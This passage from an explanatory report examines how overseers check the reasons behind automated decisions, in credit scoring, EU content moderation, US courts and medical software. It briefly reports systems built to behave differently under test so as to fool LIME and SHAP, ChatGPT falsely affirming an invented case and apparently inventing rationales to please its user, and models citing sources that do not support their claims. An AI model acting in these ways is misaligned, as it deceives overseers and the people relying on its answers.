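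A weighted sum from LIME is even less informative. Suppose it shows the predicted chance of repayment rising with the size of the loan, which seems backwards. The lender requires a 60 per cent chance. The model estimates 40 per cent for a €10,000 loan and 42 per cent for a €12,000 loan, while the true figures are 41 and 39. The model is wrong about the effect of loan size, but its estimates still lead the lender to refuse both loans, which is the correct decision.

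Huang and Grote reply, in effect, that this sets the bar too high. They think an explanation only has to give enough information to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision, so it has to show a serious possibility of error. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. An employer looking for the smallest change would report the missing year. Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact that he would have been hired if he were white, because race is not a permissible reason.

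This reply works better for complaints about discrimination than for complaints about accuracy. Kenji has grounds for complaint whether or not he would have been good at the job, so he does not need to know the correct decision. For someone who only thinks the model has misjudged them, an error in a similar case is very weak evidence of an error in their own, since most models make some errors. If that were enough for a review, almost everyone who was refused could have one.

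Even in a discrimination case, Kenji needs the right counterfactual, and the employer has a motive to give him a harmless one. Checking each characteristic separately is not enough. A model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only their race or only their sex would not have changed the result. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to try.

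Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this too and argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already cover it. They add that the right to express one's point of view could let people submit evidence the model never considered. These rights would cost companies money and might expose proprietary information. But CK would probably have learned more from a few queries with a different age or address than she did from the phrase "equal weighting". She would still have had to trust D&B to run the queries on the real model, because software can be built to treat test cases differently from real ones, as the scoring systems that fooled LIME and SHAP were.

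### A public record of every moderation decision

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to send a statement of reasons to anyone whose content they restrict, even if the person doesn't ask for one. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, suspending an account and stopping payments. The statement must set out the facts relied on, the law or the company's own rule that the content broke, any use of automation, and how to appeal. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible".

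Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU had to contribute from the start, and others from February 2024. By 20 January 2024 the database held 2.8 billion records, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024).

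They counted 33 fields about the content and the decision. Eight were always compulsory, eleven were compulsory in some circumstances and eight were optional, while the Commission's documentation was unclear about the other six. These are some of the most informative fields:

| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Ground for the decision | Illegal content, or a breach of the platform's terms |
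| Category | One of 17 values, such as animal welfare or scams |
| Category specification | A more detailed label (optional) |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text of up to 5,000 characters (compulsory) |
| Legal ground | For illegal content, the law concerned, in up to 500 characters |
| Explanation of illegality | Free text of up to 2,000 characters |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partly or not at all |

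The record has no field for how to appeal, although the user's own statement must include this. It also leaves out the post, to protect privacy. For instance, if a marketplace removed a listing for a kitchen knife, the public record might not show that the item was a knife. It might give a breach of terms as the ground, "other violation" as the category and "this item is against our policies" as the facts.

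### What researchers found in the database

Kaushal and colleagues analysed all 131 million statements that the very large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. The platforms cited a breach of their own terms in 99.8 per cent of cases and illegality in 0.2 per cent. Google Shopping supplied 52 per cent of the statements, while X supplied 0.03 per cent. TikTok and Google Shopping were among the platforms that fully automated most or all of their decisions. X reported no automation, either in finding content or in deciding what to do with it.

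*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) found that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. A difference this large could reflect how the platforms moderate or how they fill in the form. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. Platforms also seldom used the optional fields that would have made their reasons more specific.

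*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) summarises several later audits that reached similar conclusions. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the platforms they studied gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) matched 100 of TikTok's statements with the most relevant clauses of its terms, and judged that both were often broad enough to be catch-all phrases. The Commission issued common templates for platforms' transparency reports in November 2024, but Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that platforms still followed different procedures afterwards.

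Ranucci and colleagues argue that this is partly due to the form itself, not just to platforms doing the minimum. One of its 17 categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its official subheadings include nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform does not allow. Other categories cover many of the same violations. The marketplace could correctly file the knife under either prohibited products or "other violation". Most of the categories also name a kind of harm, so a platform that suspends a seller for failing to verify their identity has no specific category to choose.

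The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an older language model, sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the 17 categories. The model used "other violation" more than any other category, for 21 per cent of its labels, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This is much weaker evidence than the overlap in the form itself. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30 per cent of the model's labels matched, and only 12 per cent matched for "other violation".

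Ranucci and colleagues also treat the 99.8 per cent figure as the share of statements in a catch-all category, but Kaushal and colleagues measured the ground for the decision, which is a separate field. A platform can give a breach of its terms as the ground and still choose a specific category such as scams, so the figure does not show that almost every reason was generic.

### One detailed answer or millions of short ones

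An auditor can learn things from the database that no single statement would reveal. Someone who reads that their video "violates our community guidelines" cannot tell whether a person wrote this about their video or software pastes it into every notice. An auditor who found the same sentence in a million records would know that software pastes it in. The database can also show which platforms leave decisions to software, and where the platforms' figures in it conflict with what they publish elsewhere.

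The database cannot show whether a particular reason is true. CK noticed that something was wrong because she could compare the explanation with the refusal, and the two did not fit. A user who receives a statement of reasons knows what they posted and can judge whether "nudity" describes it. An auditor who has only the public record cannot make that comparison, and so cannot tell a false reason from a true one. The database also contains only restrictions, so an auditor cannot use it to work out what share of all posts a platform removes, or whether the platform leaves up similar posts by other people. Kaushal and colleagues caution that a low count does not by itself prove that a platform broke the law, since the platform may have failed to report its decisions or may have made fewer of them.

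The expert in Vienna wanted to combine the two kinds of evidence by comparing CK's explanation with a year of scores that D&B had calculated in the same way. Auditors could do something similar for moderation if they could see the posts behind a random sample of records. With a sample of 300, they could estimate the share of reasons that do not fit the post to within about six percentage points. To find out whether the stated reasons had caused the removals, they would also need to rerun the platform's software on altered posts. Article 40 of the DSA provides for researchers to get data from platforms, but Ranucci and colleagues report that this access has been unreliable.

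## Courts: invented citations and reasons supplied afterwards

Judges have more power than most overseers. They can fine a lawyer for citing a case that does not exist, and they can make a government agency hand over the files behind a decision. Case citations are also unusually easy to look up, because in the US they normally give the volume and page where the opinion begins.

### Cases that do not exist

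The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers replied with a brief citing several decisions that Avianca could not find. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

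Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help with research. He faulted the lawyers heavily for standing by the cases after Avianca and the court had questioned whether they existed.

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Some courts now spell out what this involves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 change to one state's rules requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

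These rules cover whether a cited case exists and supports the argument, but not faithfulness, meaning whether the case actually led the lawyer to that argument. Lawyers usually know which side they are on before they look for precedents, and judges don't mind if they find the best one last. A legal argument is a justification, so the judge can test it without knowing how the lawyer arrived at it. Post-rationalization is therefore a normal part of a lawyer's job, although it would be a fault in a credit notice.

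Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. NPR (2025) reported that the list had 206 cases in July 2025. It then grew by an average of more than four cases a day, and when the legal-software company Vaquill checked it on 12 October 2026, it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more. It also doesn't give the total number of filings prepared with AI, so it can't be used to calculate how often the problem occurs.

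The growth is still evidence against the view that fines and publicity are enough to stop invented citations. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about the first case would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but he later called that hope naive (Willison 2025). Fines may have prevented some invented citations, but more people now use AI to write filings, and some of them represent themselves and may never have heard of Rule 11.

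An argument can be right even if a citation supporting it is invented. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course about AI and still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told the agency that some lawyers win despite the fakes "because they were right on the merits". But Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and can damage the reputation of the judges they name.

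Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the sources. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search engine Perplexity. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

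Such errors are worse in a judge's opinion than in a lawyer's brief, because an opinion is supposed to explain the decision as well as defend it. An authority that software supplied and the judge never read was not one of the judge's reasons. Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version that still blocked the state law, which suggests that the faulty passages had not been decisive.

### Real cases that do not support the point

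Publishers of legal databases offered AI research tools as a remedy for invented cases. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches real decisions and the model answers from them. By 2023 LexisNexis was promising "hallucination-free" legal citations, and its competitors made similar claims.

Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, fixing their plan before they collected results. They put about 200 legal questions, some with a false premise, to one tool from LexisNexis, two from Thomson Reuters, and the general-purpose model GPT-4. They judged whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. The three legal tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4.

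The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or was misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that did not support the statement, so these rates do not measure how often the tools invented cases. For example, an answer might state that tenants may withhold rent when the heating fails, and cite a decision that only requires the landlord to repair the heating. The case exists, but it does not support the claim. RAG makes invented cases less likely because it gives the tool real ones to use, but the tool can still easily make this kind of error.

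Even at the lowest rate, 17 per cent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one faulty answer, assuming the errors are independent. The study's questions may well have been harder than a typical lawyer's, which would make this estimate too high.

The figures describe products from 2024, and both the tools and their underlying models have since changed. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 research questions. All four products scored higher than the lawyers overall, on a scale that included the quality of the sources cited. That result does not give a current rate of misgrounded citations, but it suggests that the older error rates are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Nobody had measured how often lawyers themselves cite a case for something it does not say, so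 the older rates also lacked a human baseline. Misgrounded citations still occur in practice, and the UNC Law Library cites a 2026 appeal decision, *United States v. Farris*, in connection with errors by RAG tools.

Courts probably catch invented cases far more often than real cases cited for claims they don't support. Charlotin's list consists mostly of fake citations, which are easier to find and harder to excuse. A lawyer who stretches a real precedent can argue, sometimes correctly, that it is a matter of interpretation.

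### An agency must stand by its original reasons

Government agencies have less freedom than lawyers to supply reasons after a decision, under a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had refused to let a utility company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission said earlier court decisions about managers' duties required the refusal, but the Supreme Court read those decisions and disagreed.

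The Commission's lawyers also argued that its experience of company reorganisations justified the order. The Court would not consider this argument, because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, even if its lawyers can later think of better ones.

The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won against the managers in the Supreme Court in 1947. Removing a bad reason had not changed the decision, much as removing the payslip would not have helped the housing applicant whose tax return also showed too high an income. But the Commission had to state the new reason itself, in a form the managers could challenge.

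*Chenery* is less help against an agency that invents a good reason before it announces its decision, as happened in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents that came out during the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

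The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question, but it rejected his explanation because the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". In the terms used for AI citations, the stated reason had support but was not faithful. The Court sent the case back to Ross's department for a genuine explanation, and the government dropped the question soon afterwards.

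Under the ruling, officials may leave political reasons unstated as long as the reason they do give is genuine. Judges start by assuming that it is. They normally look only at the agency's own record of the decision, and they question officials about their thinking only after strong signs of bad faith.

### The cancelled humanities grants

Both precedents came up in a case about decisions that officials made with ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who decided the case, explains how this happened.

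NEH staff had first rated recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to other topics the new president opposed. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, then took over. Neither had any experience of managing grants. They read the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet but none of the applications.

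Fox pasted the descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. He then copied the explanations into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale".

ChatGPT returned "yes" for a project on how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also returned "yes" for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, with the explanation that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion.

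Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, was the first person to check these reasons. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them, but he could see that some were weak, and the short reasons helped him find mistakes. He wrote to Fox that a project should keep its money wherever the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

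The recipients saw none of this. They got what the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), in an earlier opinion, called "identical emails." One version of the letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and that the grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the agreement. It did not mention DEI, and nobody had checked whether individual recipients had broken the terms of their grants. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

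Scholars' associations and individual grant holders sued in May 2025. The government produced 27 documents as its record of the decision. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in December that this could not be the whole record, because it did not explain how anyone had selected the grants. Citing the rule against after-the-fact reasons, she ordered the government to add the missing material and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from DOGE. About 3,700 more documents followed, revealing for the first time the keyword searches, the use of ChatGPT and the extent of DOGE's role.

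On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they violated freedom of speech, they discriminated on grounds such as race, religion and sex, and DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide whether they were also arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, because it was unclear whether her court could hear that claim. The census case and the *Chenery* rule opened the files, but the plaintiffs won on other grounds.

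The ruling may not be final, because the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes an appeal before the Second Circuit. NEH is restoring awards to comply with the ruling, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards*. McMahon did not order immediate payment, and she left NEH free to take new action against a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant. The managers in *Chenery* similarly found that defeating a bad reason did not prevent a later decision against them for a better one.

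### What the written reasons let the judge see

The ChatGPT rationales were useful evidence even though many were poor reasons. McMahon could compare each one with the project description to check whether the description supported it. For the plastics project and the Boston recordings, it clearly did not. Once she had the spreadsheet, the check took a few minutes per grant.

The rationales also recorded the criterion that DOGE had used. A column headed "DEI Rationale" is hard to reconcile with a letter about breaches of a grant agreement. Comparing rows was more revealing, because ChatGPT classed a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI but not one for veterans in West Texas. Its rationale for the second was that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The two projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker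 evidence than an experiment that changed only the veterans' ancestry, but she also found hundreds of rationales based on race, sex or another protected trait.

Some of the explanations may well be post-rationalizations that don't show why ChatGPT answered yes. Fox's prompt made the model answer before explaining, so the words of the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand".

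The government tried to use this distance between ChatGPT and its users as a defence, arguing that Fox had used the tool only to draw out context from the descriptions. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. Neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for fake cases, an excuse that courts do not accept.

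Under this reasoning, the model's faithfulness is legally unimportant, because an organisation that adopts an output as its reason is responsible for that reason, whatever went on inside the model. This rule seems sensible, since otherwise officials could escape responsibility by using a tool they did not understand.

Whether the DEI label decided the fate of each grant is a separate question, and the figures in McMahon's opinion give a rough picture. She wrote that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because of the label alone. Her opinion also says that DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, and that no grant with the label could be kept.

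| Label in the spreadsheets | To cancel | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Related to DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not related to DEI | about 420 | about 40 |

On these figures, roughly nine in ten of the grants without the label were cancelled too, so changing a yes to a no would probably not have saved a typical project. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and the opinion treats a grant's origin under President Biden as a second reason for the cancellations. For most grants, either reason alone may have been enough, which is another case of overdetermination.

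This did not harm the plaintiffs, because McMahon held that both reasons were unconstitutional. But if it had been lawful to cancel grants from the previous administration, a grant holder who proved that the DEI label was absurd might still have lost the money.

McDonald's later claim under oath that he had been the "final decider" helped his side's case, but McMahon gave it little weight because he had written the opposite in an email at the time and could not explain why some grants had survived. Fox testified that ChatGPT had been right to label a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in 1873, because it was "focused on a singular race", and she accepted that as confirmation. Both men testified long after the decision, but Fox's testimony matched the spreadsheets and damaged his own side's case.

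### What is cheap to check and what takes a lawsuit

A clerk can find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists, and a program could check every citation in a brief as it arrives. Checking whether the case supports the claim takes longer, especially when later cases have changed what the decision means. Software that scores how well a source supports a sentence, which researchers use on AI search engines, might help by picking out the citations to read first. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do much of this checking even if the court doesn't require it.

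Finding the cause of a decision requires discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery made a difference in the grants case. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later she held that the evidence on this point was beyond dispute. The free-speech claim needed discovery less, and she had already found, from the thin record then available, that it was likely to succeed.

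Getting the fuller record took months of litigation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that in February 2026 McMahon granted a motion to compel the government to produce evidence, then denied its request to reconsider. Some material may be permanently lost. One group of plaintiffs asked for sanctions over missing messages that officials had sent on Signal, a private messaging app. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that the officials should have kept the messages, but denied sanctions because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that anyone had meant to hide evidence.

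Few people who receive an automated refusal could bring a case like this. The grant holders had national associations behind them and could sue as a group over $100 million. Job applicants in Colorado cannot sue over a false notice, so they never reach discovery on that claim, and a small loan is rarely worth a lawsuit under ECOA. A court's power to uncover causes is therefore probably more useful to large groups and the few individuals who find a lawyer willing to take the case than to most people who are refused.

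Courts can also ask whether a system is generally reliable, without tracing the cause of a particular output. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence would require an expert when presented by a person. The output would have to meet the existing tests for expert testimony, including that it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method that fits the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. A party could meet these tests with evidence of past accuracy, even if nobody could identify which part of the input produced the result.

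Discovery in the grants case produced Fox's prompt, ChatGPT's answers and the lists he made from them, but not the reason a history of plastics counted as DEI. The lawyers could have put altered grant descriptions through ChatGPT to see which words changed the answer. They would have had to do it soon, because OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT, and a test in 2026 might have used a different model from the one Fox used.

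## Medicine: letting the clinician check the basis of a recommendation

US law on medical software relies on clinicians to check a recommendation before they treat anyone, whereas the lawyers in the grants case checked long after the decisions were made. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that its makers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of its advice independently. The makers can then sell it without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and works.

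### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

Software has to meet all four of the act's criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), illustrates them with examples.

| | What the act requires | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace | A treatment planner that also reads PET scans |
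| 2 | It works from medical information, such as symptoms, published trials and guidelines | A risk calculator that uses genetic variants of no established relevance |
| 3 | It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An alarm that announces sepsis |
| 4 | Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so as not to rely mainly on it | A predictor of heart trouble in the next 24 hours |

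Some of the distinctions are subtle. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device.

The FDA interprets the third criterion as allowing lists of options, ranked or unranked, but not instructions, so a tool that names one treatment does not meet it. In revised guidance from January 2026, the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This concession makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who sees one answer instead of a list has less reason to compare options.

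### What the software should show

The guidance does not bind developers, who may use other ways to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and on whose data, so that a doctor can judge whether those people resemble her own patients. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or corrupted. The most important information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader. These recommendations also cover proprietary software.

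One of the agency's examples is a tool that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. To meet the fourth criterion, it lists the diagnosis and demographic details it searched for, shows how it selected the studies, and provides the full reports with a short summary of each study's strength. It also marks the studies that best match the patient. An oncologist could open the top report and find within minutes, for example, that the study excluded people over 75.

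The FDA also says it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance which facts in the record it matched to the criteria in a guideline. If the software works by matching facts to criteria, this display accurately explains how it reached its recommendation. But a language model could write an equally convincing paragraph after reaching its answer some other way, and a doctor could not tell the two displays apart. The FDA's guidance says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether their display is usable. The statutory criterion concerns the maker's intention, so a maker does not have to prove that clinicians who read the display catch more bad advice.

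### Source attributes in health records

Separate federal rules cover electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of HHS, certifies record systems, and certified systems support care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals (HHS, 2023). A rule from December 2023 requires developers of certified systems to give users "source attributes" for the decision-support tools they supply. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

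For a simple alert, the attributes include the publication it is based on and who paid for its development. A predictive model has 31 attributes, including its inputs, its training data, uses to avoid, and results from tests on outside data. These attributes describe the tool rather than the individual recommendation. A doctor could learn whether anyone had tested a sepsis model at another hospital, but not which of her patient's readings had triggered its alert.

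ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes to remove the requirement for these "model cards" as part of a plan to drop 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The requirement remains in force for now. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the removal would take effect on the day ONC publishes a final rule.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That probably describes the evidence fairly, but developers had been complying for only about a year, which is little time to demonstrate it. Busy doctors may well never open a model card. The people most likely to miss having one are the hospital staff who choose the software and have time to read about it.

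### Reasons for refusing prior authorization

Insurers also make decisions about treatment. Many US health plans require prior authorization, meaning a doctor needs the insurer's approval before providing certain care. Since 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programmes, has required some insurers to give the doctor a specific reason when they refuse. The rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and plans sold on the federal marketplace. It applies whether or not the insurer used software, but it does not cover drugs.

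CMS has suggested that a specific reason might contain, for example, the coverage criteria the insurer applied or an explanation of how the patient's records failed to support the treatment. If an insurer refuses a back scan because "the file shows no physiotherapy in the last six weeks", the doctor knows what to send, whereas she would have to guess if the reason were only "not medically necessary".

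Doctors are better placed to check the reason given for a refusal than most people who receive one, because they know the patient and have the records. But that reason may not be what led to the refusal. Software might have flagged the request because of its cost, and a reviewer might then have looked for a criterion the patient didn't meet.

### Do the sources back the answers?

Doctors also ask general-purpose language models questions, and the sources cited in the answers help only if they support what the model wrote. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford built a program called SourceCheckup to check whether they do, and described an early version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024).

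SourceCheckup first generates questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, the doctors' reference UpToDate, and a medical forum on Reddit. The model under test answers with links to its sources. The program then splits the answer into separate statements, and GPT-4 judges whether the linked pages support each one. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model attached that source to a different sentence. An answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements pass.

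To find out whether GPT-4 was a reliable judge, the researchers had doctors assess hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than a doctor, because a consensus cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose three doctors are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions. Any two of them will agree on 82 per cent of cases, but their majority will be right on 97 per cent. A fourth judge who is just as accurate will agree with the majority on 88 per cent. The result suggests that GPT-4 was about as good as a doctor at this narrow task, which is good enough to make large tests affordable.

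The early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The best performer, GPT-4 with web search, had no support for about 30 per cent of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Only about 10 per cent of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. The final paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, covered seven models and found that between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported.

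Some of the errors could have harmed a patient. One answer recommended starting at 360 joules with a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, which use less energy. Citations were weakest for questions based on the Reddit forum, where only 30 per cent of GPT-4's answers were fully supported, and the people who ask such questions are the least able to check the answers.

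### Newer tools and exact quotations

Those models are now old, and invented sources have become rare in at least one specialised product. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for clinicians that receives more than a million questions a day. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) looked up all 4,979 references the tool gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed no fabrications. It did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

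In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions, along with relevant sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim, rather than just a link, so that a doctor could check the claim without opening another document. A program compared the quotations with the guidelines, and a language model judged whether each quotation supported every detail of its claim. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

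| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a search of the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the models could copy text accurately, but they often quoted too little of it. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The source text it quoted supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention 12 weeks. Outright contradictions were very rare.

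The last column shows that much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections given to the models. A failure in this test therefore often results from a badly chosen quotation rather than a false claim, and telling the models to support every point improved most of their scores. The figures are not comparable with SourceCheckup's, because a whole web page is more likely than a short quotation to contain the necessary sentence. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

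Doctors disagree about which answers are easy to check. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models without knowing which was which. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. But when two doctors compared the same pair of answers for ease of verification, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.09 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the other four measures, kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38.

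OpenEvidence's win calls for caution because the company ran the survey, using questions from its own users, and only 1.2 per cent of the doctors it emailed completed it. In the main analysis, the doctors saw the answers without their citations, so they could judge "source quality" only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. Yet OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality. The ranking was similar among doctors who saw the citations.

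### Notes linked to the recording

AI note-taking products, often called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Some link each sentence of the note to the part of the conversation it came from. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, divided into short segments labeled with time and speaker. A language model writes the note from the transcript, and the product stores the matching segments for each sentence. In Abridge, a widely used scribe, a doctor can select a phrase in the note to see the corresponding words and play the audio. Amazon's HealthScribe attaches the matching segments' identifiers to each sentence so that other companies can build a similar display.

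If the note says that the patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug, the doctor can listen to ten seconds of audio and hear whether the patient said 15. Few checks take less effort. The doctor was also in the room and may remember what the patient said.

The audio matters because a note can match the transcript and still be wrong if the speech-recognition software made a mistake. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that one scribe, Nabla, deleted the original recordings for data-safety reasons, so doctors could not check the transcript against them. Links also don't help doctors find omissions. If the patient mentioned chest pain and the note leaves it out, there is no sentence to click on, and the doctor has to remember it or read the whole transcript.

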